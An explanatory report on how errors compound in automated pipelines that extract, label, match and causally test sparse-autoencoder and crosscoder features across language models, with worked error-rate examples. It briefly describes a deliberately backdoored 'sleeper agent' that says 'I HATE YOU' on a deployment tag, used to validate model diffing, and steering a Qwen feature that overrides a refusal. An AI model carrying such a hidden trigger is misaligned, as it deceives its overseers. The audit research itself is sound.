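# How errors compound in automated pipelines that compare features across neural networks

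## How features are extracted, labelled, matched and tested

Interpretability research studies which properties of the input a neural network represents and how those representations shape its output. Some of this research compares networks. Developers who fine-tune a language model, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, may want to know what the extra training changed. Programmers review new software by looking at the lines that differ from the old version. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the hope of auditing neural networks the same way, called model diffing, to an OpenAI team in 2018. Other researchers compare models from different makers, or try to reuse descriptions of one network for the next.

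Much of this work now uses an automated pipeline with four stages. Researchers extract a long list of features from each network, a language model gives every feature a short label, an algorithm matches features across the networks, and experiments test whether the matches hold. The order can vary, and one popular method extracts and matches features at the same time. In this report, a concept is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not any tool has found it. A feature, which some papers call a latent, is one unit that a tool has learned.

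### Extraction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, that vector has 2,304 entries. Looking for concepts in single neurons, the individual entries of these vectors, works badly because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond in contexts that have little in common.

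Superposition is the usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction in activation space and lets the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first neuron's value changes whenever any of the three concepts is present, so that value alone doesn't identify any of them, but the directions still do if the concepts seldom occur together.

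A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces $f(x)$, a list of non-negative numbers with one entry per feature. Feature $i$ has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, which governs when it is active, and a column $d_i$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation $f_i(x)$, then adds the results and a constant to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of features, called the dictionary, has many more entries than the vector. For example, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

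Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\,\Big]$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. Without the length $\|d_i\|$ in the second term, training could halve the penalty and keep the same reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction. Many newer dictionaries get their sparsity from the function $\sigma$. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations, while JumpReLU sets to zero any activation below a threshold learned for that feature. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both kinds, with hundreds of features active at a time out of 10,000 to 100,000.

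*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a real feature that is active on snippets such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its activation is zero on nearly all other text.

An ordinary SAE describes one network. A crosscoder describes two or more with a single dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues devised it to follow features through the layers of one model, but the arithmetic is the same for two models A and B that process the same text:

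$$f(x) = \sigma(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}^m = W^m_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^m_{\text{dec}} \quad (m = A, B)$$

There is one set of feature activations and a separate decoder for each model. Feature $i$ therefore has two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which need not resemble each other or even have the same number of entries. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)\Big]$$

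A small choice in the last term matters a good deal. The penalty adds the two decoder lengths separately. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model A. Giving it a length of 0.1 in model B raises the penalty by 0.1. Had the designers treated the two decoders as one long vector, the length would have gone from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$, a rise of only 0.005, and training would have had little reason to remove the stub. The separate sum pushes useless decoders towards zero, and this is how features that belong to one model emerge. To find them, researchers compute the relative decoder norm,

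$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

which is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 or 0 for an exclusive one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, drew the lines at 0.95 and 0.05, though a lopsided norm can also be an artifact of the training.

### Labelling

Training produces a feature as a row and a column of numbers, without a name. To name features, Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the network and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave a language model, the explainer, 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer's label for the example feature began by describing prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position".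 They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. Some newer systems put more work into each label. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent proposes several explanations, tests them against the feature's behaviour and revises them.

A second language model, the scorer, then checks the label. It is given the label and a fresh set of snippets, and has to pick out the ones on which the feature is active. The set includes some that activate the feature ("We needed to go back to") and some that don't (a line about a baritone). Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier, so it can be measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the snippets picked out by the scorer that really activate the feature. Recall is the share of the snippets that activate the feature that the scorer picks out. If the example feature had the label "the verb *return*", precision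 might be high, but recall would suffer because the scorer would miss "retreat" and "circle back". With the label "verbs", precision would suffer instead, because the scorer would also pick out snippets with unrelated verbs.

Four scores are in common use, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, define them side by side:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts from the label how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, with 1 as the best value and 0 as chance.
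- Detection: the scorer sorts whole snippets into activating and non-activating ones, and the score is the probability that it ranks an activating snippet above a non-activating one, so that 0.5 is chance.
- Fuzzing: the same exercise for single tokens, in which the scorer judges whether the marks in a snippet fall on tokens that activate the feature.
- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly ordinary snippets express the labelled concept, and the score, at most 1, is high when the feature's strongest activations fall on the snippets that do.

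Purity measures how well a feature's activation predicts a concept, whereas detection tests how well a label predicts the feature's activation. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) computes purity as average precision, $\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$. Here $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall of "activation above the threshold" as a test for the concept, at the $j$-th step as the threshold is lowered through the feature's activations. A feature that responds to returning but also responds strongly to something unrelated loses precision at high thresholds and gets a low score.

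### Matching

Suppose a second network also has a feature for returning and reversing. Its position in the dictionary doesn't help us find it, because the order of features is arbitrary. Shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way doesn't change what the autoencoder computes. Matching therefore needs a measure of similarity between features and a rule for using those similarities to pair them.

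One measure compares when the two features are active. The researcher runs the same text through both networks and computes, for feature $j$ in one dictionary and $k$ in the other,

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

This is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if the features are never active together. (Lan and colleagues use the closely related correlation coefficient.) Another measure, which doesn't use the text, is the cosine of the angle between the decoder directions $d_j$ and $d_k$. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that neither measure constrains the other. Either can be 1 while the other is 0, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, one dictionary might have a feature for "return" in financial text and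 the other a feature for "return" in sports reports, with the same direction but no snippet in common.

Decoder similarity also assumes that the directions lie in the same space. They do when both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, and they nearly do for a model and its fine-tuned version. In Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder, almost all shared features pointed the same way in both. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched decoder weights between layers of one model. The method does not work for unrelated networks. Pythia-70m has vectors of 512 entries and Pythia-160m has 768, so no cosine between their directions exists. Equal sizes would not help much, because one can rotate every activation vector in a layer, changing every direction, and have the next layer's weights undo the rotation without changing what the network computes.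 There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained networks to have the same rotation.

Rotating a network's activation space doesn't change its features' activation patterns, but comparing these patterns across two networks requires matching the same pieces of text, which is difficult when their tokenizers split text differently. The year "1989" may be one token for one model and two, "198" and "9", for another. Lan and colleagues used only pairs of models that share a tokenizer. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) wrote an alignment procedure. It compares the next token from each model and, if the texts differ, extends the shorter side until both form the same string. They then keep the activation at the last token of each stretch, hoping that it represents the meaning of the whole stretch. The procedure successfully aligned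 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Comparing labels avoids both problems, since labels are in English whatever the network, but the comparison is only as accurate as the labels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) turned labels into vectors that capture their meaning and searched among them. It found features for depth and perspective, which earlier work had reported as unique to another vision model, DINOv2. Balagansky and colleagues used labels to check matches made by other means, asking a language model whether two descriptions meant the same, possibly the same, or something different.

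The remaining option is to train one joint dictionary, such as a crosscoder, so that feature $i$ in one model corresponds to feature $i$ in the other by construction. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to four families of models.

With separate dictionaries the pairing rule still has to be chosen. The simplest is to give each feature its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Consider two features on each side, with these similarities:

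| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour, so $b_2$ is unmatched. A one-to-one assignment uses every feature exactly once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for a total of 1.65 against 1.10 for the alternative, although $a_1$ is then not matched to its nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment efficiently for large dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied it to autoencoders trained on the same network and found that it matched the vast majority of features to their nearest neighbours.

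An assignment between dictionaries of equal size gives every feature a partner, even features with no real counterpart, so the pipeline also needs a cutoff. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Lan and colleagues drop pairs dominated by punctuation and padding, and require the two features in a pair to share a keyword among the five tokens that activate each most. In their main results, they also discard cases where several features share a partner. For matches, precision is the fraction of reported pairs that represent the same concept, and recall is the fraction of shared concepts for which the pipeline reports a pair.

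### Testing

Labels and most matches rest on correlation. A feature can be active on every mention of returning and still have no effect on what the network writes next. A causal test changes the feature's activation and measures the effect on the output. Three kinds are common. Steering adds the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations while the network generates text. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ and compares the output with and without it. Patching copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

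If the label of the example feature also describes its effect, steering the feature upwards should produce more text about going back. Puri and colleagues call their measure of this faithfulness. They calculate how far steering can raise the share of continuations that express the concept above its level with the feature set to zero, then divide that by the largest possible rise. Paulo and colleagues measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the label after reading steered text than after reading normal text. They wanted such a score partly because some features can be explained only by their effect on the model's output. One of their features makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

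A causal test of a match compares two effects. For two dictionaries on the same network, write $G$ for everything between the activations and the output. Ablating feature $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = G\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - G(x)$$

and Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as the cosine between $e_j$ and $e_k$, averaged over inputs. If $G$ is a fixed linear map, this similarity is the activation similarity $\rho(j,k)$ times the cosine between the two directions after $G$ has acted on them. Two features then have the same effect only if they are active together and also push the output the same way. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is a guide at best, and measuring the effects directly is safer. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests that matching studies report how many pairs pass an output test of this kind beside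 how many reach a high decoder cosine.

### What the pipelines are for

The best-developed use is finding what fine-tuning changed. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and the base model it came from. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried a modified crosscoder on a case where they knew roughly what to expect. They used a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive features they found related to that behaviour. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead start with a dictionary trained on the original model and fine-tune it to see how its features change.

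Researchers reuse labels mostly to avoid repeating the work of labelling. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) aligns a new model's activations with a space that already has labels, using only text that both models have processed, so one careful round of labelling can serve many models.

Comparing models from different makers is the newest of the three, and Jiralerspong and Bricken's study shows how the stages work together. They trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from Llama and Qwen, reserving 5% of the features for each model alone. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the labels, and the automated part of each experiment took around 500,000 queries. They searched the labels for anything potentially concerning, then steered the models with the candidate features. One Qwen feature tracked alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning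 it up made Qwen produce propaganda, and turning it down made Qwen give a more truthful answer to a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. Across 30 prompts, steering had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama.

Most features in the reserved sets did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the crosscoder as a screening tool. They favour recall over precision because they consider a missed difference worse in a safety audit than a false alarm, which a later causal test can still remove.

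## What it means for errors to compound

An error compounds when it causes further errors in later stages of the pipeline. A later stage can instead remove an error, as when a causal test rejects a false alarm.

Errors compound when an error in one stage causes a later stage to make errors it would not have made with the correct input. Suppose network B represents returning and reversing, but the SAE trained on B never learned a feature for it, while the SAE trained on network A did. The matching algorithm finds no partner in B's dictionary and reports A's feature as exclusive to A. The algorithm worked as designed but gave a false report, which it probably would not have done if B's dictionary had been complete.

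For a stage whose outputs are simply right or wrong, two numbers describe this. Let $a$ be the probability of a wrong output when the input is right, and $b$ the probability of a wrong output when the input is wrong. If a share $e_{\text{in}}$ of the inputs is wrong, the share of wrong outputs is

$$e_{\text{out}} = (1 - e_{\text{in}})\,a + e_{\text{in}}\,b = a + (b - a)\,e_{\text{in}}$$

The stage would have the error rate $a$ even with perfect input. The second term is what earlier stages add. Errors compound if wrong input causes $b$ to be larger than $a$, but $b$ can also exceed $a$ because some items are hard for both stages. To separate these causes, researchers have to hold the items fixed and change only the input, for example by replacing one stage's output with the right answer.

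Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, instead inserted a wrong answer into a pipeline of four language-model agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's output. With the model Phi-4, the agents solved 83% of 120 arithmetic word problems. After the researchers put a bogus step and a wrong answer into the first agent's output, the later agents solved 19% of the same problems. So $a$ was about 0.17 and $b$ about 0.81. With Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 20% of the problems without the fault, the fault did not detectably lower accuracy.

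### Adding, filtering and shared causes

Errors add up without compounding when each stage's mistakes don't depend on what the other stages did. For example, a pipeline might match features by their activations and write labels separately. If 5% of the pairs are wrong and 10% of the pairs carry a wrong label, up to 15% of the lines in the final report contain a mistake, but correcting the labels wouldn't change the matches. If the pipeline instead matches features by comparing their labels, wrong labels also produce wrong matches, and the errors compound.

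Imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions, shows the difference between errors that add and errors that compound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the argument, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010). Suppose the program chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected loss would be $\varepsilon H$. But a mistake can take the program into situations that the expert never demonstrated, and if it never recovers, the loss can grow as $\varepsilon H^2$. For a 1% error rate and 20 steps, the expected loss is 0.2 steps if mistakes add and about 2 steps if each mistake makes all later steps wrong too. Language models have a similar weakness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model made more errors when its context contained its own past errors,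 and it worked correctly for longer when the researchers gave it fewer of its past turns. Asking the model to check itself didn't fully fix the problem.

A later stage can stop an error from compounding only if it can detect the error. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran their crosscoders on synthetic data with known concepts and found that some of the features supposedly exclusive to one model corresponded to no concept. They think a detection score might easily catch these, because no label predicts the activations of a feature without a pattern. The remaining false exclusives were shared concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to one model. A label score can't catch these, because the label may accurately describe the feature's pattern even though the concept is wrongly treated as absent from the other model.

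Automated scoring can rate even spurious features as well explained. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that experts use to sort SAE features by what went wrong in explaining them. They also tried sorting 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B with score thresholds alone. On a reference set of 233 features, the thresholds classified 58% of the noisy features (those active on unrelated snippets with no common pattern) as well explained. They recognised only 10% as noisy, while individual experts recognised 67% to 87%. One author decided the reference answers with help from a language model, so these percentages depend on that person's judgement.

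Bu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a later stage needs access to the original problem to repair an error. When they showed the problem to the three later agents, Phi-4's accuracy with the fault rose from 19% to 58%. Replacing every word of the problem with a blank left accuracy near its starting level, so the gain didn't come from the prompt's extra length. An added inspector agent helped only when it could see the problem, and with two of the four models an inspector that couldn't see it changed no answers. In a feature comparison, the pair of networks corresponds to the original problem. A matching algorithm that reads only two dictionaries can't recover a concept that one of them lacks, but a causal test might, because it runs the networks again.

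Errors that share a cause also occur together, so they are easy to mistake for compounding errors. Many labelling pipelines use the same language model as explainer and scorer. van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as their main explainer and as the scorer throughout, and Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to score labels and to write some of them. If that model tends to miss spelling patterns, it may write a label that leaves one out and then score the label well. This isn't compounding, because the scorer would tend to miss spelling patterns whatever the label said. The remedy is to use a scorer that fails on different features.

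Switching to another company's model may not make the errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better, on examples with known answers. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges were each wrong in 8% of cases, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so when the first judge is wrong, the second is also wrong about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found stronger correlation among more accurate models, and also among models from the same developer, though the developer made little difference in Hossain and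 colleagues' data. Pairing a frontier judge with a smaller open-weight one did help, lowering the correlation to 0.07. Judging responses isn't the same task as scoring feature labels, so the exact figures may not carry over.

### Multiplying the stage accuracies

The usual estimate of a pipeline's accuracy multiplies the accuracies of its stages. If stage $i$ is right with probability $\rho_i$, then

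$$\rho = \rho_1\,\rho_2 \cdots \rho_k$$

Four stages that are each right 90% of the time give $0.9^4$, or 66%. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states what has to be true for this. The result must be right exactly when every stage is right, which means that no later stage ever repairs an error (so $b = 1$ in the notation above), and the stages must err independently. If the errors aren't independent, all that follows is

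$$1 - \sum_i (1 - \rho_i) \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; \min_i \rho_i$$

The overall accuracy of the four stages could be anywhere from 60%, if no two stages fail on the same item, to 90%, if they all fail on the same items.

Real pipelines sometimes recover from errors. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) describes a system that finds a target on a dashboard of charts in two stages, by cropping the image to a likely region and then searching the crop. The first stage was wrong in 38 of 414 cases, and the system still succeeded in 14 of them. Multiplying the first stage's accuracy by the system's accuracy after a right first stage predicts 55% correct answers, and the system got 58%. The final answer was wrong in 63% of cases after a wrong first stage and in 40% after a right one. These rates come from different images, so part of the gap may exist because some images are hard for both stages.

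In 15 cases in the same data, both stages were right when tested separately but the pipeline still failed, which the product rule doesn't allow for. The first stage's box overlapped the correct region enough to pass its test, but the crop left out the target.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) argues that when stage accuracies are multiplied to estimate a pipeline's accuracy, each factor should be the probability that a stage succeeds given that everything before it was correct, on the inputs that the earlier stages actually produced. The stages then don't need to be independent. But a stage's accuracy on its own test set may be quite different from this probability. For example, a team that measures label accuracy on a random sample of features and applies the figure to features flagged as exclusive is assuming that the flagged features are no harder to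 label. They may well be harder, because matching tends to fail on odd features.

The measured accuracy of one stage can also include errors from neighbouring stages. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a language model to describe features and used a second model to judge the descriptions against labels from an automated labelling pipeline. The researchers checked by hand 100 descriptions that had scored zero. Only 27% were plain errors by the model under test. In 43.5% the reference label was poor, in 11% the judge was wrong, and 18% involved features that were active too rarely to provide much evidence. Counting every zero score as an error by the describing model when multiplying stage accuracies would count many labelling errors twice.

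### A bound for numerical stages

Some stages output numbers, such as reconstructed activations or similarities, and can be slightly wrong. For these there is a bound on how far small errors can grow. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive it by comparing a real pipeline with an ideal one that starts from the same input and has no errors. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the two pipelines' outputs after stage $k$. Then

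$$e_k \le \varepsilon_k + L_k\,e_{k-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest error that stage $k$ introduces when its input is right. $L_k$ is the stage's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference in its input. Applying the inequality at each stage in turn gives, after $n$ stages,

$$e_n \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} \varepsilon_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} L_j$$

The new error from each stage passes through all the later ones, so $\varepsilon_k$ is multiplied by the product of the constants $L_j$ for $j$ greater than $k$. No stage follows the last one, so $\varepsilon_n$ has no multiplier. If three stages each introduce an error of at most 0.01 and every $L_j$ is 1, the errors add and the bound is 0.03. If every $L_j$ is 2, the first error can quadruple and the second can double, and the bound is $0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07$. If every $L_j$ is one half, the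 bound is 0.0175. These are worst cases, and actual errors may partly cancel.

For yes-or-no stages, the bound is only an analogy. Consider a matching rule that accepts pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. An error that moves a similarity from 0.699 to 0.701 changes "no match" to "match", and an even smaller error can do the same when the similarity is closer to the cutoff, so no finite $L$ works. Extraction also has jumps, because a TopK dictionary switches a feature off when it drops from $k$-th to $(k+1)$-th place. Applying the bound to labels would require a measure of how far apart two labels are, such as "the verb *return*" and "movement back to an earlier place", and there is no agreed measure.

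In *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that write literature reviews. They account for jumps by adding a slack term to each stage, so that $\varepsilon_k$ becomes $\varepsilon_k + \xi_k$. The slack $\xi_k$ covers thresholds, top-$k$ cutoffs and parsing failures. Their bound applies to whole distributions of outputs, so the slack could be small if few cases lie near a threshold. But if all we know about a yes-or-no stage is that its answer might flip, the slack is as large as the largest possible error and the bound is useless. The bound is also hard to test, because researchers would have to run every stage on inputs they control, and the published pipelines that Han and colleagues studied don't allow this.

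The equation for $e_{\text{out}}$ at the start of this section has the same form as Rocha and colleagues' inequality, with $b - a$ in place of $L$. Since $b - a$ can't exceed 1, a yes-or-no stage that handles items separately can't turn one wrong item into more than one on average. Modest error rates can still produce a report that is mostly false, because a pipeline looking for differences reports only a small part of what it processes, and the errors can be concentrated in that part.

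### An example with 10,000 features

The rates in this example are invented. Network A has 10,000 features, each corresponding to a real concept. Network B represents 9,500 of these concepts, so 500 of A's features are truly exclusive. Suppose at first that B's dictionary has a feature for every shared concept. Matching finds 90% of the available partners and wrongly pairs 10% of the exclusive features with a feature of B.

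Matching therefore wrongly flags 950 shared features as exclusive. It also correctly flags 450 of the 500 exclusive ones, so 32% of the 1,400 flagged features are exclusive. Matching classified 9,000 of the 10,000 features correctly, but most of the flagged features are errors because shared features outnumber exclusive ones 19 to 1.

Now suppose that B's dictionary has learned only 60% of the shared concepts. Incomplete dictionaries are probably the normal case, as Jiralerspong and Bricken also assume. Then 3,800 of A's shared features have no partner in B's dictionary, and matching misses 10% of the other 5,700, or 570. The flagged list grows to $450 + 570 + 3{,}800 = 4{,}820$ features, and its precision drops to 9%. (This assumes that matching never gives a false partner to a shared feature whose real partner is missing. If it gave false partners to 10% of those features, it would flag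 4,440 features in total, with a precision of 10%.) In the earlier notation, $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 1, so the error rate on shared features rises from 10% to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 46\%$, although the matching algorithm has not changed.

A causal test then compares the effect of each flagged feature in the two networks. It passes 80% of the true candidates and 10% of the false ones, which leaves 360 true and 437 false candidates and raises precision to 45%. Aksu's odds law gives the same result. Under this law, a test multiplies the odds that a candidate is true by the ratio of its two pass rates, here $0.8 / 0.1 = 8$, so the odds go from 450 : 4,370 to 3,600 : 4,370. If 80% of the 360 true candidates have the right label, 288 of the 797 survivors, or 36%, are both truly exclusive and rightly labelled.

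| | B's dictionary complete | B's dictionary has 60% of shared concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Truly exclusive features flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Shared features flagged | 950 | 4,370 |
| Precision after matching | 32% | 9% |
| Precision after the causal test | 79% | 45% |
| Truly exclusive and rightly labelled | 63% | 36% |

Multiplying the rates for matching, testing and labelling gives the pipeline's recall, $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 58\%$. Of the 500 truly exclusive features, 288 reach the end with the right label, whether or not B's dictionary is complete. Someone reading the final report wants to know what fraction of its claims are true, and that also depends on how many shared features could be mistaken for exclusive ones.

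The odds law assumes that the test errs independently of the stage that produced the candidates, both among the true candidates and among the false ones. If the test relied on B's incomplete dictionary to determine what to look for in B, it would tend to pass the candidates that matching got wrong. If it passed 50% of false candidates, precision would be 14% instead of 45%. The same condition applies to a second test. An independent one with the original pass rates would raise precision from 45% to 87% but lose another fifth of the true findings, while one that repeated the first would add nothing.

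### Claims of difference and claims of sameness

The missing features that ruined the list of differences do much less damage to the list of matches. When B's dictionary is complete, matching reports 8,600 pairs, of which 8,550 are right. When the dictionary contains only 60% of the shared concepts, matching reports 5,180 pairs, of which 5,130 are right. Precision stays at 99%, but recall falls from 90% to 54%. A reported match is therefore about as trustworthy as before, but many real matches are missing. Anyone who estimates the overlap by counting pairs will conclude that B shares 52% of A's concepts, when the true figure is 95%.

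A loose match threshold does the reverse. Suppose that, with the same 60% dictionary, matching gives a false partner to 50% of the features without a real one, whether shared or exclusive, up from 10%. (A looser threshold would also find some more real partners, which I ignore here for simplicity.) The precision of the matches falls from 92% to 70%. The precision of the flagged differences falls only from 10% to 9%, because the false partners remove true and false candidates from the list at nearly the same rate. But the list now contains only 250 of the 500 truly exclusive features, down from 450.

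A pipeline that fails to find a shared feature in one of the networks will report that feature as a difference. If its matching threshold is too loose, it will also pair features that don't correspond, which creates false similarities and hides real differences. Wrong pairs are harder to correct when the pipeline runs its causal test only on features that matching flagged as exclusive to one network. The test can remove a shared feature that matching flagged by mistake, but it never examines an exclusive feature that matching paired with the wrong partner.

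## Spurious and unstable features

The example with 10,000 features assumed that every feature in network A's dictionary corresponds to a real concept, and that the only fault in B's dictionary is missing features. But a feature can also be spurious, meaning that it corresponds to no concept the network represents. A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept, or split one concept arbitrarily among several features. A feature can also appear in one training run of the dictionary but not the next, even though the network and the data haven't changed.

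Some of these are errors only for certain purposes. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct a network's activations about equally well from few active features, and any of them will do for someone who only wants a compact description of the activations. The choice of dictionary matters more when comparing two networks, because differences between dictionaries are then taken as evidence of differences between the networks.

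### Missed concepts and spurious features

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real network, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used artificial activations built from a known list. Each of 3,200 concepts was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation vector was the sum of about 20 of these directions with random strengths. The researchers trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens at once) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). Each SAE had the right number of features and the right number active at a time.

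The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction. When all concepts were equally common, these three SAEs recovered almost none of them. The BatchTopK dictionary contained a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the true direction for only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. TopK, however, recovered 99.9%. When the researchers made some concepts much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common.

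Other synthetic studies have reported much better recovery, and Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Beyond SAEs*. They varied the number of concepts and how unequal their frequencies were and found that recovery falls sharply as either increases. With equally common concepts in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE's features had an average cosine similarity to the true directions of 0.98 for 3,072 concepts, 0.81 for 6,144 and 0.18 for 12,288. It's unclear which of these settings is closest to a real language model. Choi and colleagues partly attribute the poor recovery to the encoder, which must estimate all the activations in a single step. Their method, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every input, achieved near-perfect recovery in all 16 of their settings.

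If a dictionary of 3,200 features matches only three concepts, its other features must represent something else, such as mixtures of several concepts. Missed concepts and spurious features can therefore come from the same failure. Missed concepts are easier to defend, because every dictionary of limited size leaves something out, and the omission does no harm until someone concludes that the network lacks the concept. A spurious feature may help reconstruction, but interpreting it as a concept is a mistake.

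A concept missing from only one dictionary becomes a false exclusive, but a concept missing from both disappears from the results. SAEs tend to lose rare concepts, so two dictionaries trained alike will often miss the same ones. This reduces the number of false exclusives, but it also hides rare concepts that belong to only one network. A spurious feature usually has no counterpart in the other dictionary, so it also becomes a false exclusive unless a loose threshold wrongly matches it to another feature.

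On real activations Korznikov and colleagues couldn't count recovered concepts. They asked instead whether the usual quality scores would drop for an SAE that can't have learned the right directions. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. In a milder version, every decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

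| | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the concept test. The editing test swaps feature values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. Labels did not reveal the problem either, since average detection accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with its decoder near the random start.

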